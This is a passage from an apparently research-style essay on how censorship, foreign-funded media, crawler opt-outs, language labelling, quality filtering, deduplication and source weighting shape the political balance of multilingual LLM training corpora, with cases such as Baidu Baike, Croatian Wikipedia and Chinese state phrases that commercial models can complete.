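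The administration asked Congress for $153 million to close the agency, but Congress provided $652.7 million for 2026, about a quarter less than the year before. Courts have also ruled against parts of the order's implementation. In November 2026, an appeals court found that the administration had illegally fired VOA's director (Democracy Now!, *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump Admin Illegally Fired Head*, 2026).

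Radio Free Asia still operates but produces less text. It resumed its Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur services in February 2026. Radio Free Asia (2026) says that its language teams work on contract and mostly make podcasts, short videos and social media posts. It is rebuilding its Korean and Mandarin desks before those for other languages. The Uyghur service has published some articles in 2026, but the English-language *Uyghur* page has had almost no new items. In late September 2026, the newest item there was from May, and the one before that was from September 2025.

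The cuts will affect what future models learn about recent events more than they affect the overall balance of the training text, because corpora such as FineWeb-2 combine many years of crawls. If a foreign broadcaster publishes 2,000 pages a year in a language for ten years and the home government's outlets publish 3,000 a year, the broadcaster has 40% of their combined pages. If it then closes and the government's outlets continue at the same rate, its share falls only to 36% after two years, but it has no pages about events in those two years.

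Other publishers may not fill the gap. The German Marshall Fund's *Washington Silences Its Own Voice* argues that news made for audiences in unfree countries in their own languages is still scarce. Exile newsrooms could cover some of the same stories, but few of them publish in the smallest languages.

The text VOA still publishes may also have a different slant. In January 2026 the American network NPR reported that an official had urged editors at VOA's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four VOA journalists have since sued, alleging that managers made VOA publish White House talking points nearly word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. If the allegations are true, a corpus builder can't assume that VOA's pages from 2026 have the same slant as those from 2023.

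### Does text from abroad correct for censorship?

Text from abroad can restore facts and arguments that a government suppresses. A well-documented report on Uyghur forced labour is useful evidence even if its author's other opinions are unusual among Uyghurs. Adding such text also helps a model present the full range of views on a question.

Material published abroad is much less useful for estimating how many people hold each view. Suppose a language has 20 million speakers at home, 40% of whom oppose a policy, and one million abroad, 90% of whom oppose it. Overall, 42% of speakers oppose the policy. Suppose also that, because of censorship, only 5% of the pages published at home are critical of it, compared with 90% of the pages from abroad. For the corpus to show 42% opposition, 44% of its pages on the policy would have to come from abroad, although only 5% of speakers live there.

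Even then, 93% of the critical pages would come from abroad, so the corpus would contain the right amount of criticism but underrepresent critics at home. Critics at home may object to a policy because it raises the price of bread, while exiles may object because they want the government to fall. The two groups can also disagree about foreign sanctions, since people at home bear most of the hardship. A model trained on this corpus would learn the exiles' arguments and might attribute them to everyone who opposes the policy.

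Foreign-funded text has a further bias, because sponsors choose which languages and subjects to pay for. Radio Free Asia lists Uyghur forced labour, interviews with Chinese spies and dissidents, and North Korea's military among its main stories of the past year. The governments concerned try to hide these subjects, so its reporting on them adds a lot. It probably adds less on questions such as pensions or school fees, where censorship may also hide disagreement but foreign sponsors have little reason to pay for coverage.

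## Scholarship and encyclopedias by language

Historians, political scientists and encyclopedia editors cover many of the same disputes as news outlets, and readers expect them to weigh the evidence. Governments and organised groups can influence this work too, and it makes up a small part of most web corpora.

### How much scholarship is in English

Estimates of the English share of scholarship range from half to nearly all, depending on which journals a database includes. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compares Web of Science, a commercial index that selects journals partly by how often researchers cite them, with OpenAlex, a free index that accepts almost any scholarly work with adequate records. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) uses a third database, Dimensions, to track publication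 languages from 1990 to 2023. *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing* (Khanna, Ball and colleagues, 2022) studies 25,671 journals that run on Open Journal Systems, free software popular with universities and learned societies.

| Source | What it counts | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Articles, 2000–2020 | 96.4% |
| Dimensions | Publications in 2023 | 85.5% |
| OpenAlex, as labelled | Articles, 2000–2020 | 75% |
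| OpenAlex, after hand checks | Articles, 2000–2020 | 68% |
| Open Journal Systems | Journals active in 2020, by main language | 49.7% |

The last row counts journals rather than articles, and 45% of the journals are Indonesian, so it is not a global estimate. It does show how much the older indexes leave out, since Web of Science includes only 1.2% of these journals. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) looked at nearly six million records that appear in both Web of Science and OpenAlex, and about 99% were in English. Nearly all the linguistic variety in OpenAlex therefore comes from works that Web of Science doesn't list.

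The language labels in OpenAlex are often wrong because the database detects an article's language from its abstract, or from its title if there is no abstract, and many articles in other languages have an English abstract. Céspedes and her co-authors had 14 people check the full texts of a sample, verifying the language of 5,747 articles. They estimate that OpenAlex labels about 5.5 million Chinese articles and 4 million Russian ones as English. It holds 93% more Chinese articles than it labels as Chinese, and only 63.7% of the articles with that label are actually in Chinese. A search for articles labelled Chinese would therefore find only about a third of the Chinese articles in the database (0.637/1.93), and the same calculation gives about a third for Russian.

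Better software would fix only some of these errors. Holmberg Sainte-Marie, Kozlowski and colleagues (2025), in *Sorting the Babble in Babel*, tested several detection programs on hand-checked articles and described an English article with a Latin title. A program that sees only the title and correctly identifies it as Latin will mislabel the article.

Political disputes belong mostly to the social sciences and humanities, which use languages other than English more than the natural sciences do. According to Pradier and colleagues, almost all natural science publications are in English, compared with 91.3% in the social sciences and humanities. About 40% of social science and humanities journals publish in another language or in several, but almost half the articles in multilingual journals are in English. French scholars in these fields still have their own debate, and barely half the references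 in a typical French journal article are to English works. All these figures probably overstate the use of English, because of the labelling errors and because the databases miss many small journals.

The English share in Dimensions has also been falling since 1990, when it was 93.9%, mainly because of growth in Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. Part of that growth comes from better indexing.

### Which scholarship enters training corpora

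The main open collection of papers for pretraining, peS2o, contains about 40 million open-access papers, all in English. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, built it from its own research database. Models have to learn from scholarship in other languages mostly through general web crawls, so how much they learn from a country's scholarship depends heavily on whether its journals are free to read.

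Indonesia's scholarly journals are usually openly available. A 2014 government decree required universities to make their scientific publications open, and the country had 11,535 active journals on Open Journal Systems in 2020. Small publishers like Indonesia's also tend to be more multilingual. According to *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy* (2025), 23.1% of journals that charge neither authors nor readers accept two languages, compared with 9.7% of open journals that charge authors.

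Even a free article may be missing from a corpus in its own language. Most journals publish articles as PDF files, while corpora such as FineWeb-2 take their text from web pages. The crawler may collect only the page that describes the article, which often has an English abstract. An Indonesian-language study of a local election could then add text only to the English part of the corpus.

Chinese scholarship is much harder for a crawler to reach because most of it is in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a subscription database that *Digital Publishing and the New Academic Ecosystem* (2024) describes as a near monopoly. In March 2023, China's internet regulator imposed new oversight rules on some types of content in CNKI, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). Foreign subscribers then lost access to theses, conference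 papers, census data and statistical yearbooks, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). The University of California's libraries announced only in April 2024 that their access was back.

Few corpora report how much of their text in each language is scholarly. *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) comes close to doing so for a Pashto corpus of 2.8 million documents, assembled from existing web corpora and 32 websites. The percentages below are calculated from Rahman's counts.

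| Source type | Share of documents | Share of words |
|---|---|---|
| Web corpora | 51.5% | 61.9% |
| News radio | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| Aggregators and blogs | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Afghan news sites | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Encyclopedia (Wikipedia) | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Books and reports in PDF | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Other | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Scholarship is only part of the 6.5% made up of books and reports, which also include government documents. Two American-funded stations, Radio Azadi and Voice of America, supplied about a third of all the documents. A model trained on this corpus would learn far more about Afghan politics from American-funded journalists than from historians.

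Small sources can still matter. The PDF files contributed 35% of the distinct words in the corpus, although some of these may be scanning errors. When Rahman left out Wikipedia, a model's score at recognising names in Pashto text fell by almost half. That result comes from a single training run, and the test consists of Wikipedia text, so it doesn't show that Wikipedia has a similar effect on political answers.

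### The articles missing from two Chinese databases

Governments can limit research by closing archives or making some subjects dangerous for a scholar's career. These limits leave little evidence, because nobody can list the studies that scholars decided not to attempt. Deleting published work is easier to document if someone has kept a copy.

Glenn Tiffert, a historian of China, compared paper copies of two law journals from the 1950s, *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, with their digital versions. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 11% of the content was missing from the digital versions. The History News Network reports that the same 63 articles were missing from CNKI and a second database, sponsored by the Chinese government. This is very unlikely to have happened by accident. Tiffert could not determine when the articles disappeared.

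Most of the missing articles took one side of an argument, defending ideas such as the presumption of innocence and the view that law stands above politics and class. Certain authors, especially those with Western influences who had fallen out of favour with the party, had almost all their articles removed. The remaining articles are genuine, but they make a dispute among Chinese lawyers look more like a consensus.

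Few libraries hold these journals in print, according to beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base*, so a similar deletion elsewhere could easily go unnoticed. But two law journals from the 1950s are too little evidence to estimate how much else is missing from CNKI.

### Is English-language scholarship a neutral substitute?

Most scholars who write in English about a repressive country work outside it. Like exile journalists, they can therefore publish what its government suppresses, as Tiffert's article shows, but their work isn't neutral.

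Foreign historians of China use the same databases as Chinese historians. According to a summary of Tiffert's article, *Peering down the Memory Hole*, the deletions risk spreading sanitised history around the world. The Chinese government has also pressured foreign publishers, including Cambridge University Press, according to China Economic Review. Scholars who need visas or permission to use an archive have another reason to avoid some subjects.

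English-language journals also influence which questions researchers ask. Khanna and colleagues quote the sociologist Syed Farid Alatas, who describes scholars in poorer countries as torn between highly ranked international journals and local ones in their own languages. An Indonesian political scientist who chooses an international journal has to interest foreign editors, who may care more about Islamist parties than about village budgets. The English-language articles on Indonesia can therefore each be accurate but together give a poor idea of what Indonesians argue about.

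It may also draw little on the local literature. Pradier and colleagues found that 98.9% of the references in their data were to works in English. Even in the countries that publish least in English, the share was 92% or more. These figures are too high, because databases miss more of the references to and from works in other languages. But English-language journals still cite almost only works in English, so a debate that took place in Portuguese may not appear in them at all.

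How much a corpus loses by relying on English therefore depends on the country. Brazilian scholars can criticise their government in Portuguese, and much of their work is free to read, so replacing it with English-language research would remove a broad and open debate. For Chinese politics since 1949, English-language work adds arguments and evidence that Chinese journals cannot print. But that work can't show how scholars in China would disagree if they were free to, and it adds nothing to the Chinese part of a corpus unless someone translates it.

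### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

Encyclopedias are free and easy to crawl, but they too are a tiny part of web corpora. Based on comparisons by Waight and colleagues, Chinese Wikipedia supplies about 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, and the company Baidu about 0.1%. Wikipedia's share is about 76,000 documents, but the Chinese edition had roughly a million articles in 2019, so most are missing, at least as pages from Wikipedia's own site. Baidu's share includes pages from its question-and-answer service as well as its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike.

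*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015, and few people in the mainland get around the block. Anyone can edit Wikipedia anonymously, and changes appear at once. Baidu Baike requires editors to register their real names and reviews every change before publication. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. It has no entry for the June Fourth Incident (the suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests), and Yang and Roberts got an error message when they tried to create one. Baidu Baike was still 16 times as large as Chinese Wikipedia in 2019, which made it attractive as training data.

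Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on each encyclopedia. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, as measured by cosine similarity. For each political word, the researchers calculated

score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words.

If "democracy" has an average similarity of 0.3 to the positive words and 0.2 to the negative ones, its score is 0.1. The researchers grouped such words into categories and, for each category, divided the difference between the two encyclopedias' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They did this once using positive and negative words that feature in party propaganda, such as synonyms of "stability" and "chaos", and once using a general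 list of positive and negative words. A minus sign in the table means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Category | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
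| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

The results for the party, the people it praises and democracy hold with both lists. The result for freedom doesn't, so Baidu Baike may link freedom with disorder without describing it more negatively in general. The two lists give opposite results for dissidents, probably because censorship leaves too little text about them. Two thirds of the 18 people in that category had more links from pages on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Baidu Baike is larger.

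These differences also affected a practical task. The researchers trained programs to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines but embeddings from either Baidu Baike or Wikipedia. For the best type of program, accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, but the errors differed in ways that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. In one type of program, the Baidu Baike version gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, and the Wikipedia version gave a positive label to a headline that blamed freedom for cancel culture.

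Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. They call Chinese Wikipedia the closest approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but Wikipedia's editors mostly live outside mainland China and may have different politics. The study therefore shows that the two encyclopedias lean differently, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia is neutral. The study's word embeddings are also much simpler than today's language models.

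### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

An encyclopedia can be strongly slanted without government censorship. According to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023), a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. The group reversed other editors' changes and blocked those who objected.

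The best-known example is Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. The regime killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and created false balance on a question of fact by giving Holocaust deniers' estimates of the number of victims as much weight as historians'.

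Croatian Wikipedia's slant was publicly known by 2013, when Croatia's education minister told pupils not to use the site. Other volunteers eventually removed many of the administrators, and Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that the group's leader was banned from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020.

Kharazian and her co-authors interviewed editors about why Serbian Wikipedia, which is in a very similar language and faced similar threats, largely escaped what happened to the Croatian edition. They propose that the Croatian edition was a more valuable target, that its administration was less open in its early years, and that it relied on personal ties rather than formal rules. With only two editions to compare, they can't tell how much each factor mattered. But their account suggests that an auditor should check who runs an encyclopedia as well as whether anyone can edit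 it.

The slant also varied by subject. An older comparison cited by Kharazian and colleagues found that the Croatian and Bosnian editions described the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed Bosniaks, as genocide, while an early Serbian version played it down. Readers would not have expected the Croatian edition's treatment of Jasenovac from its Srebrenica article.

Corrections on Wikipedia do not change text that a crawler has already copied. The Croatian text in FineWeb-2 may therefore include articles from before the clean-up, after it, or both. An auditor would have to check the crawl date of each page, because the current version of an article may differ from the one a model learned from.

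## How crawling, filtering and weighting change the balance of sources

Developers make at least five decisions about a web page before training on it: whether they are allowed to crawl it, which language it is in, whether its quality is high enough, whether it duplicates another page, and how much weight to give it. They rarely make these decisions for political reasons, but any of them can affect some kinds of sources more than others.

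The effects multiply. For two kinds of source, A and B,

final ratio of A to B = published ratio × product over all steps of (factor for A ÷ factor for B),

where the factor is the average number of copies of a page that remain after the step. Suppose state outlets publish 10 of every 100 pages about a protest. Crawlers may fetch 95% of the state pages but only 50% of the others, a quality filter keeps 15% of the state pages and 10% of the others, and each state text remains in two versions where other texts remain in one. The ratio then rises from 10:90 to 57:90 (10 × 1.9 × 1.5 × 2 = 57), and the state's share of the pages from 10% to 39%.

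### Permission to crawl

OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would obey robots.txt, and many news publishers began to block it and other AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable with sites it rates as sources of misinformation. The share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so stayed below 10%.

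Blocking also varies with political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 58% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. In FineWeb, the English corpus, sites shared overwhelmingly by supporters of one American party supplied 27.7% of tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused this increase. They also report much larger increases for a different comparison of periods, so the size of the change is uncertain.

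The shift is much larger among state media. In the English crawls Li and colleagues studied, state-controlled outlets, rather than independent ones such as the BBC, supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. With State Media Monitor's 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

Most of the rise came in two jumps. In one, in 2016, the state-controlled share went from 36% to 60% between two consecutive crawls. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of state-controlled pages more than doubling while the number of independent pages held steady. Governments are unlikely to have doubled their output within weeks, so Common Crawl had probably changed which sites it visited.

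The researchers attribute the last jump to independent publishers opting out, because independent pages fell several-fold while state-controlled ones changed far less. They date its start to late 2024, but their figures for single crawls show a first rise, from about 70% to 81%, around the start of that year. That rise came only months after publishers learned how to block OpenAI's crawler, which supports the explanation. However, the researchers infer the opt-outs from page counts rather than from the outlets' robots.txt files.

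Opt-outs can have this effect even if governments publish nothing more. If a crawl contains 60 independent and 40 state-controlled pages, and all but 6 of the independent ones opt out, the state-controlled share rises from 40% to 87% (40/46). The real figures look similar. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. State-controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

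A developer who trains on every crawl since 2013 still has the independent outlets' older articles. The Apertus team (Hernández-Cano and colleagues) removed many of these. They checked the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025 and removed the text that those files barred AI crawlers from collecting, including copies that Common Crawl had made when the owners still allowed it. This respects the owners' wishes, but it extends the recent imbalance to a decade of older news.

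Commercial developers can license some of the missing text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list newspapers, including Bild in Germany and Le Monde in France, that have licensing agreements and allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. Commercial corpora may therefore be missing less text than open ones, at least in languages whose newspapers are big enough to negotiate.

### Opt-outs in other languages

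Nobody seems to have published a similar series for any language other than English. FineWeb-2's crawls end in April 2024, before most of the last jump. Li and colleagues break down the state media in FineWeb-2 by language and country, but not by year.

Surveys of robots.txt files suggest that the effect has been weaker in most other languages. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* found that 79% of the most popular news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, compared with 20% of those in Mexico and Poland. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* reported that 30.4% of 263 South African news sites blocked an AI crawler in May 2026, more than four times the rate in Brazil.

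The Apertus figures fit this pattern. Excluding text from sites that had opted out removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the non-English losses were concentrated in the larger European languages. The loss of political news could be much larger than the 4% average, since most of the text is about other things.

Smaller languages have few independent news outlets, so a single opt-out can remove much of their independent reporting. If a language has four such sites of equal size, one opt-out removes a quarter of their text. Some outlets in countries with little press freedom have already objected to AI training. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a list kept by a standards body for the news industry, includes CamboJA News in Cambodia and the English site of the Democratic Voice of Burma. Both declare that search engines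 may use their pages but AI developers may not train on them. If state outlets in those countries do not object, a developer who honours these declarations will shift the balance of sources towards the government.

### Which language a page is in

A program labels every page with a language, and the label determines which cleaning rules apply and how many pages in that language a developer keeps. The program is most likely to mislabel pages in closely related languages such as Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian.

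These labels can be unstable, even between releases of the same corpus. The FineWeb-2 release described by Hernández-Cano and colleagues has 20.6 million Croatian pages, while the later one used by Li and colleagues has 6.2 million. Most other large languages grew by about a tenth between the two, so a change in labelling or cleaning must have caused the drop. The later release also has 21.2 million Bosnian pages, nearly twice as many as Croatian and Serbian together, although Bosnia has the smallest population of the three countries. Much of the "Bosnian" text is therefore probably Croatian or Serbian, including the Serbian state media mentioned earlier. A developer who gave Bosnian extra weight to help a small country would probably also give more weight to Serbian state media.

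Mislabelling could also affect some writers more than others. Language-identification programs learn mostly from the standard language, which news agencies use. When people write in dialect, or mix Russian and Ukrainian in one comment, their text is harder to classify, and their pages are more likely to get the wrong label or fail a cleaning rule. This is a reasonable expectation, but the page counts by language can't confirm it.

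### Quality scores and official prose

Many developers score pages for quality and keep only those that score highest. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used FineWeb-2-HQ, a version of FineWeb-2 filtered with classifiers trained to find "structured and knowledge-rich" text, to train Apertus. In 20 languages, they kept the top 33% of documents by score in the earlier stages of training and the top 10% in later stages. In every other language, they kept a random sample of the same proportion.

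Because Russian is one of the 20 languages and Ukrainian is not, Apertus was trained on Russian text selected by a classifier and on a random sample of the Ukrainian web text left after basic cleaning. If its answers about Crimea differ between the two languages, the filter could be one reason, and disagreements between Russians and Ukrainians could be another.

Filtering by a quality score could raise state outlets' share of a corpus even if the score doesn't measure anything political. State agencies employ editors and publish complete sentences full of names, dates and figures, while their critics often write in forums and comment sections. If 100 of 1,000 pages about a protest came from state outlets, a random 10% sample would contain about 10 state pages. If a filter that kept the top-scoring 10% selected 30 state pages, the state's share would triple. But exile newspapers and human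 rights reports are well edited too, so the same filter could raise the share of the government's critics in a language where they have professional newsrooms.

The evidence on what these scores reward is mostly indirect:

- *Academic structure.* *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a French essay on poetry that a multilingual classifier rated highly and a French-only one did not. The researchers suggest that the multilingual classifier had learned to respond to words such as "Introduction" and "Thesis".
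- *Density of facts.* The German filters in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) select for coherence, factual density and clarity of teaching. An official communiqué could do well on at least the first two.
- *Little sensitivity to political sources.* Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb for educational quality. The share of text that passed the usual threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, even though partisan sites were gaining ground in the corpus.

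*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones work about as well as native ones and add no English-centred bias. The derived classifiers' scores shift in languages they were not trained on, so a single cut-off score would keep too much text in some languages and too little in others. Keeping a fixed percentage of the text in each language, as Apertus did, avoids this.

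None of these studies compares how often state and independent outlets pass the filters. The comparison would be fairly easy, because FineWeb-2 and its filtered version are both public and researchers can identify state outlets by their web addresses.

Filters for offensive text also risk removing victims' accounts of violence while keeping official ones. The Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in nine languages, including Chinese and Polish but not Russian or Arabic. They had trained the classifiers on datasets with labels for several kinds of bias and for "violence and abuse". A survivor's account of a massacre may use some of the same words as a threat, whereas an official statement about "restoring order" does not. An earlier audit cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that filters for undesirable English text disproportionately removed text by and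 about minorities.

### Why scripted news survives deduplication

Deduplication programs look for pages that are nearly the same, and newspapers that print a government script usually add something of their own. In FineWeb, as Penedo and colleagues describe it, a program cuts each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. To save time, the program estimates this from 112 numerical fingerprints per page, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

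1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Suppose two newspapers print the same 400-word script and each adds 200 words about local reactions. They share about 400 of their 800 distinct sequences, so s is 0.5 and the program has only about a 5% chance of detecting the duplication. If they had changed only the headline, s might be 0.95 and detection almost certain. If 40 newspapers each added their own 200 words, nearly all the copies would stay, and a model would train on the script about 40 times but only once on a critic's essay that appeared on one website.

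The same happens with reports from independent news agencies, which many newspapers also rewrite. Deduplication therefore leaves extra weight on the source whose text the most outlets reprint. The matches that Waight and colleagues found in an already deduplicated corpus suggest that in China this source is the state.

Stricter deduplication that removed every page sharing a long passage with another would also delete articles that quote a speech to criticise it. According to Li and colleagues, FineWeb's developers remove duplicates only within each crawl because models performed worse when trained on a corpus deduplicated across all crawls. When Li and colleagues compared 3,000 state-media articles that Common Crawl had fetched more than once, 59% were identical and the rest had small differences in headers, footers or layout. An outlet with secure funding can keep its archive online and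 have it counted again in later crawls, while one that closes or loses its domain drops out of them.

### How much each language counts

After filtering, developers decide how much of each language to include. The table shows the ten largest languages in FineWeb-2, which contains no English, and a few smaller ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report these shares, and the last column shows how they chose documents for Apertus.

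| Language | Share of documents | Selection for Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13.3% | By quality |
| Mandarin Chinese | 12.7% | By quality |
| German | 9.4% | By quality |
| Spanish | 8.9% | By quality |
| Japanese | 8.2% | By quality |
| French | 7.3% | By quality |
| Italian | 4.8% | By quality |
| Portuguese | 4.2% | By quality |
| Polish | 3.0% | By quality |
| Dutch | 2.9% | By quality |
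| Korean | 1.3% | At random |
| Standard Arabic | 1.3% | By quality |
| Persian | 1.1% | By quality |
| Ukrainian | 1.0% | At random |
| Slovak | 0.6% | At random |
| Hindi | 0.5% | At random |

The ten largest languages supply three quarters of the documents. Hindi has fewer documents than Slovak, despite having many times more speakers. The Apertus team kept the languages in these natural proportions, so their model was trained on nearly 13 Russian documents for every Ukrainian one.

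Weighting a whole language up or down changes the balance of views on disputes between speakers of different languages, but not the balance within that language. For example, most non-English training text about Ukraine may be in Russian. Doubling the weight of Ukrainian would halve the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian text, to about 6 to 1. The model would also train on each Ukrainian document twice as often, including any errors and propaganda.

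Developers also increase the share of individual sources. In the last stage of pretraining, the Apertus team added 33 billion tokens of multilingual Wikipedia to a mixture that included 986 billion tokens of multilingual web text, a much larger share than Wikipedia has in ordinary web corpora. Adding Wikipedia gives its volunteer editors more influence, which helps where they are careful but does harm where a small group has taken over an edition, as happened with Croatian Wikipedia.

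### Capping the largest sites

The simplest correction is to limit how many pages each website can contribute. A developer can do this using only web addresses, without judging any site's politics, but the limit can still change the political balance of sources in odd ways. The table applies a limit of 100,000 pages per domain to the page counts that Common Crawl published for its December 2025 crawl.

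| Domain | Pages | Pages lost to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com (blogs) | 19,366,654 | 99% |
| wikipedia.org | 4,326,288 | 98% |
| voanews.com (Voice of America) | 247,673 | 60% |
| kremlin.ru (Russian presidency) | 158,407 | 37% |
| chinadaily.com.cn (Chinese state newspaper) | 130,304 | 23% |
| ria.ru (Russian state news agency) | 101,294 | 1% |
| people.com.cn (Chinese Communist Party newspaper) | 98,494 | 0% |

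Blogspot has the heaviest losses. It hosts about 244,000 separate addresses with an average of 79 pages each, many of them written by private individuals. Capping each address instead of each domain would spare these blogs, but it would also let a publisher avoid the limit by spreading its text over many addresses.

The cap would also have to depend on how much text the language has. A cap of 100,000 pages would have no effect on Uyghur state media, which have about 30,000 pages in total. No cap can do much about Chinese state wording, because it is spread thinly over many sites.

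### Reweighting by type of source

A more ambitious developer could divide sources into types and set each type's share, as in the stratified sampling Biber recommended. Each page gets a weight equal to its type's target share divided by its actual share. If state-controlled outlets supply 87% of the pages from state media and the target is 40%, their pages get a weight of 0.46 and pages from independent state media get a weight of 4.6.

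Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting samples for crawl permission. One way is to weight text from each political type of outlet by the inverse of the share that still allows crawling. Since 42% of neutral outlets and 95.9% of right-leaning ones allow OpenAI's crawler, text from neutral outlets would get a weight of 2.4 (1/0.42) and text from right-leaning ones 1.04. This method requires a political rating for every outlet, which few languages are likely to have, and assumes that outlets that allow crawling resemble those that don't. That assumption is doubtful, because the Reuters Institute found that 57% of traditional print outlets blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023 but only 31% of outlets that began online did. The extra weight would therefore go disproportionately to outlets that began online.

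Reweighting can restore the proportions of sources but not lost content. In the example where 6 of 60 independent pages remain, each would need ten times its original weight, and the corpus would still lack any arguments found only in the other 54. Such repetition need not harm a model's general ability. *Repetition over Diversity* found that German models did better with several passes over a small, well-chosen set than with one pass over a larger, less filtered one.

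To include arguments that a corpus is missing, a developer has to add text by licensing newspapers, scanning books or paying exile newsrooms for their archives. This requires knowing what is missing and getting the owners' consent. Taking text from outlets that have opted out would improve the balance of the corpus but harm the publishers that the added text is meant to help.

The definitions of the source types can also decide the result. If a developer limited state-controlled media to a small share of the Uyghur corpus, the limit would cover both Radio Free Asia and Beijing's outlets under the labels that Li and colleagues applied, but only Beijing's outlets under the 2024 labels. Chinese officials and Uyghur exiles would each have a strong preference between these labels, and the database's editors did not create their categories to settle such disputes.

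In practice the developer chooses the source types, often without speaking the language. It would be better if journalists and scholars from several political camps proposed the types for their own language, and the developer published the labels and weights with the corpus. Where the proposers can't agree, the developer can build the mixture under each proposal and measure how much the balance of views changes. If it hardly changes, the disagreement doesn't matter for training, but if it changes a lot, users should know which proposal the developer chose.

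## How the text of a language reaches a model's answers

Training a large model twice, once with state media and once without, would be the most direct way to measure how state media affects its answers, but this costs too much. Researchers have instead looked for traces of particular texts in finished models, or trained existing models further on texts they chose.

### State phrases that commercial models can complete

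In January 2025, Waight and colleagues tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on Chinese state-coordinated media. They used a statistical method to select the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, and about 1,000 phrases typical of ordinary CulturaX documents. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

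The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the continuation was close enough to the original. They measured the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and divided it by the text's length. The result had to be below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could have up to seven changes.

The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary phrases. A stricter limit of 0.2 cut the rates by about half. The researchers repeated the test with newer models when the study came out in 2026, and the result held.

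A model could also complete a phrase it had never seen if the opening allows only one likely ending. To check this, the researchers looked up the openings in a 5% sample of the Chinese part of CulturaX and calculated each one's entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the opening's occurrences that have a particular ending. Entropy is zero if the ending is always the same, and it rises as the occurrences spread over more endings. It was zero for 44% of the ordinary phrases but for only about 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, and the models still completed them at least as often. The calculation treats even slightly different endings as separate, which may inflate the entropy of some phrases.

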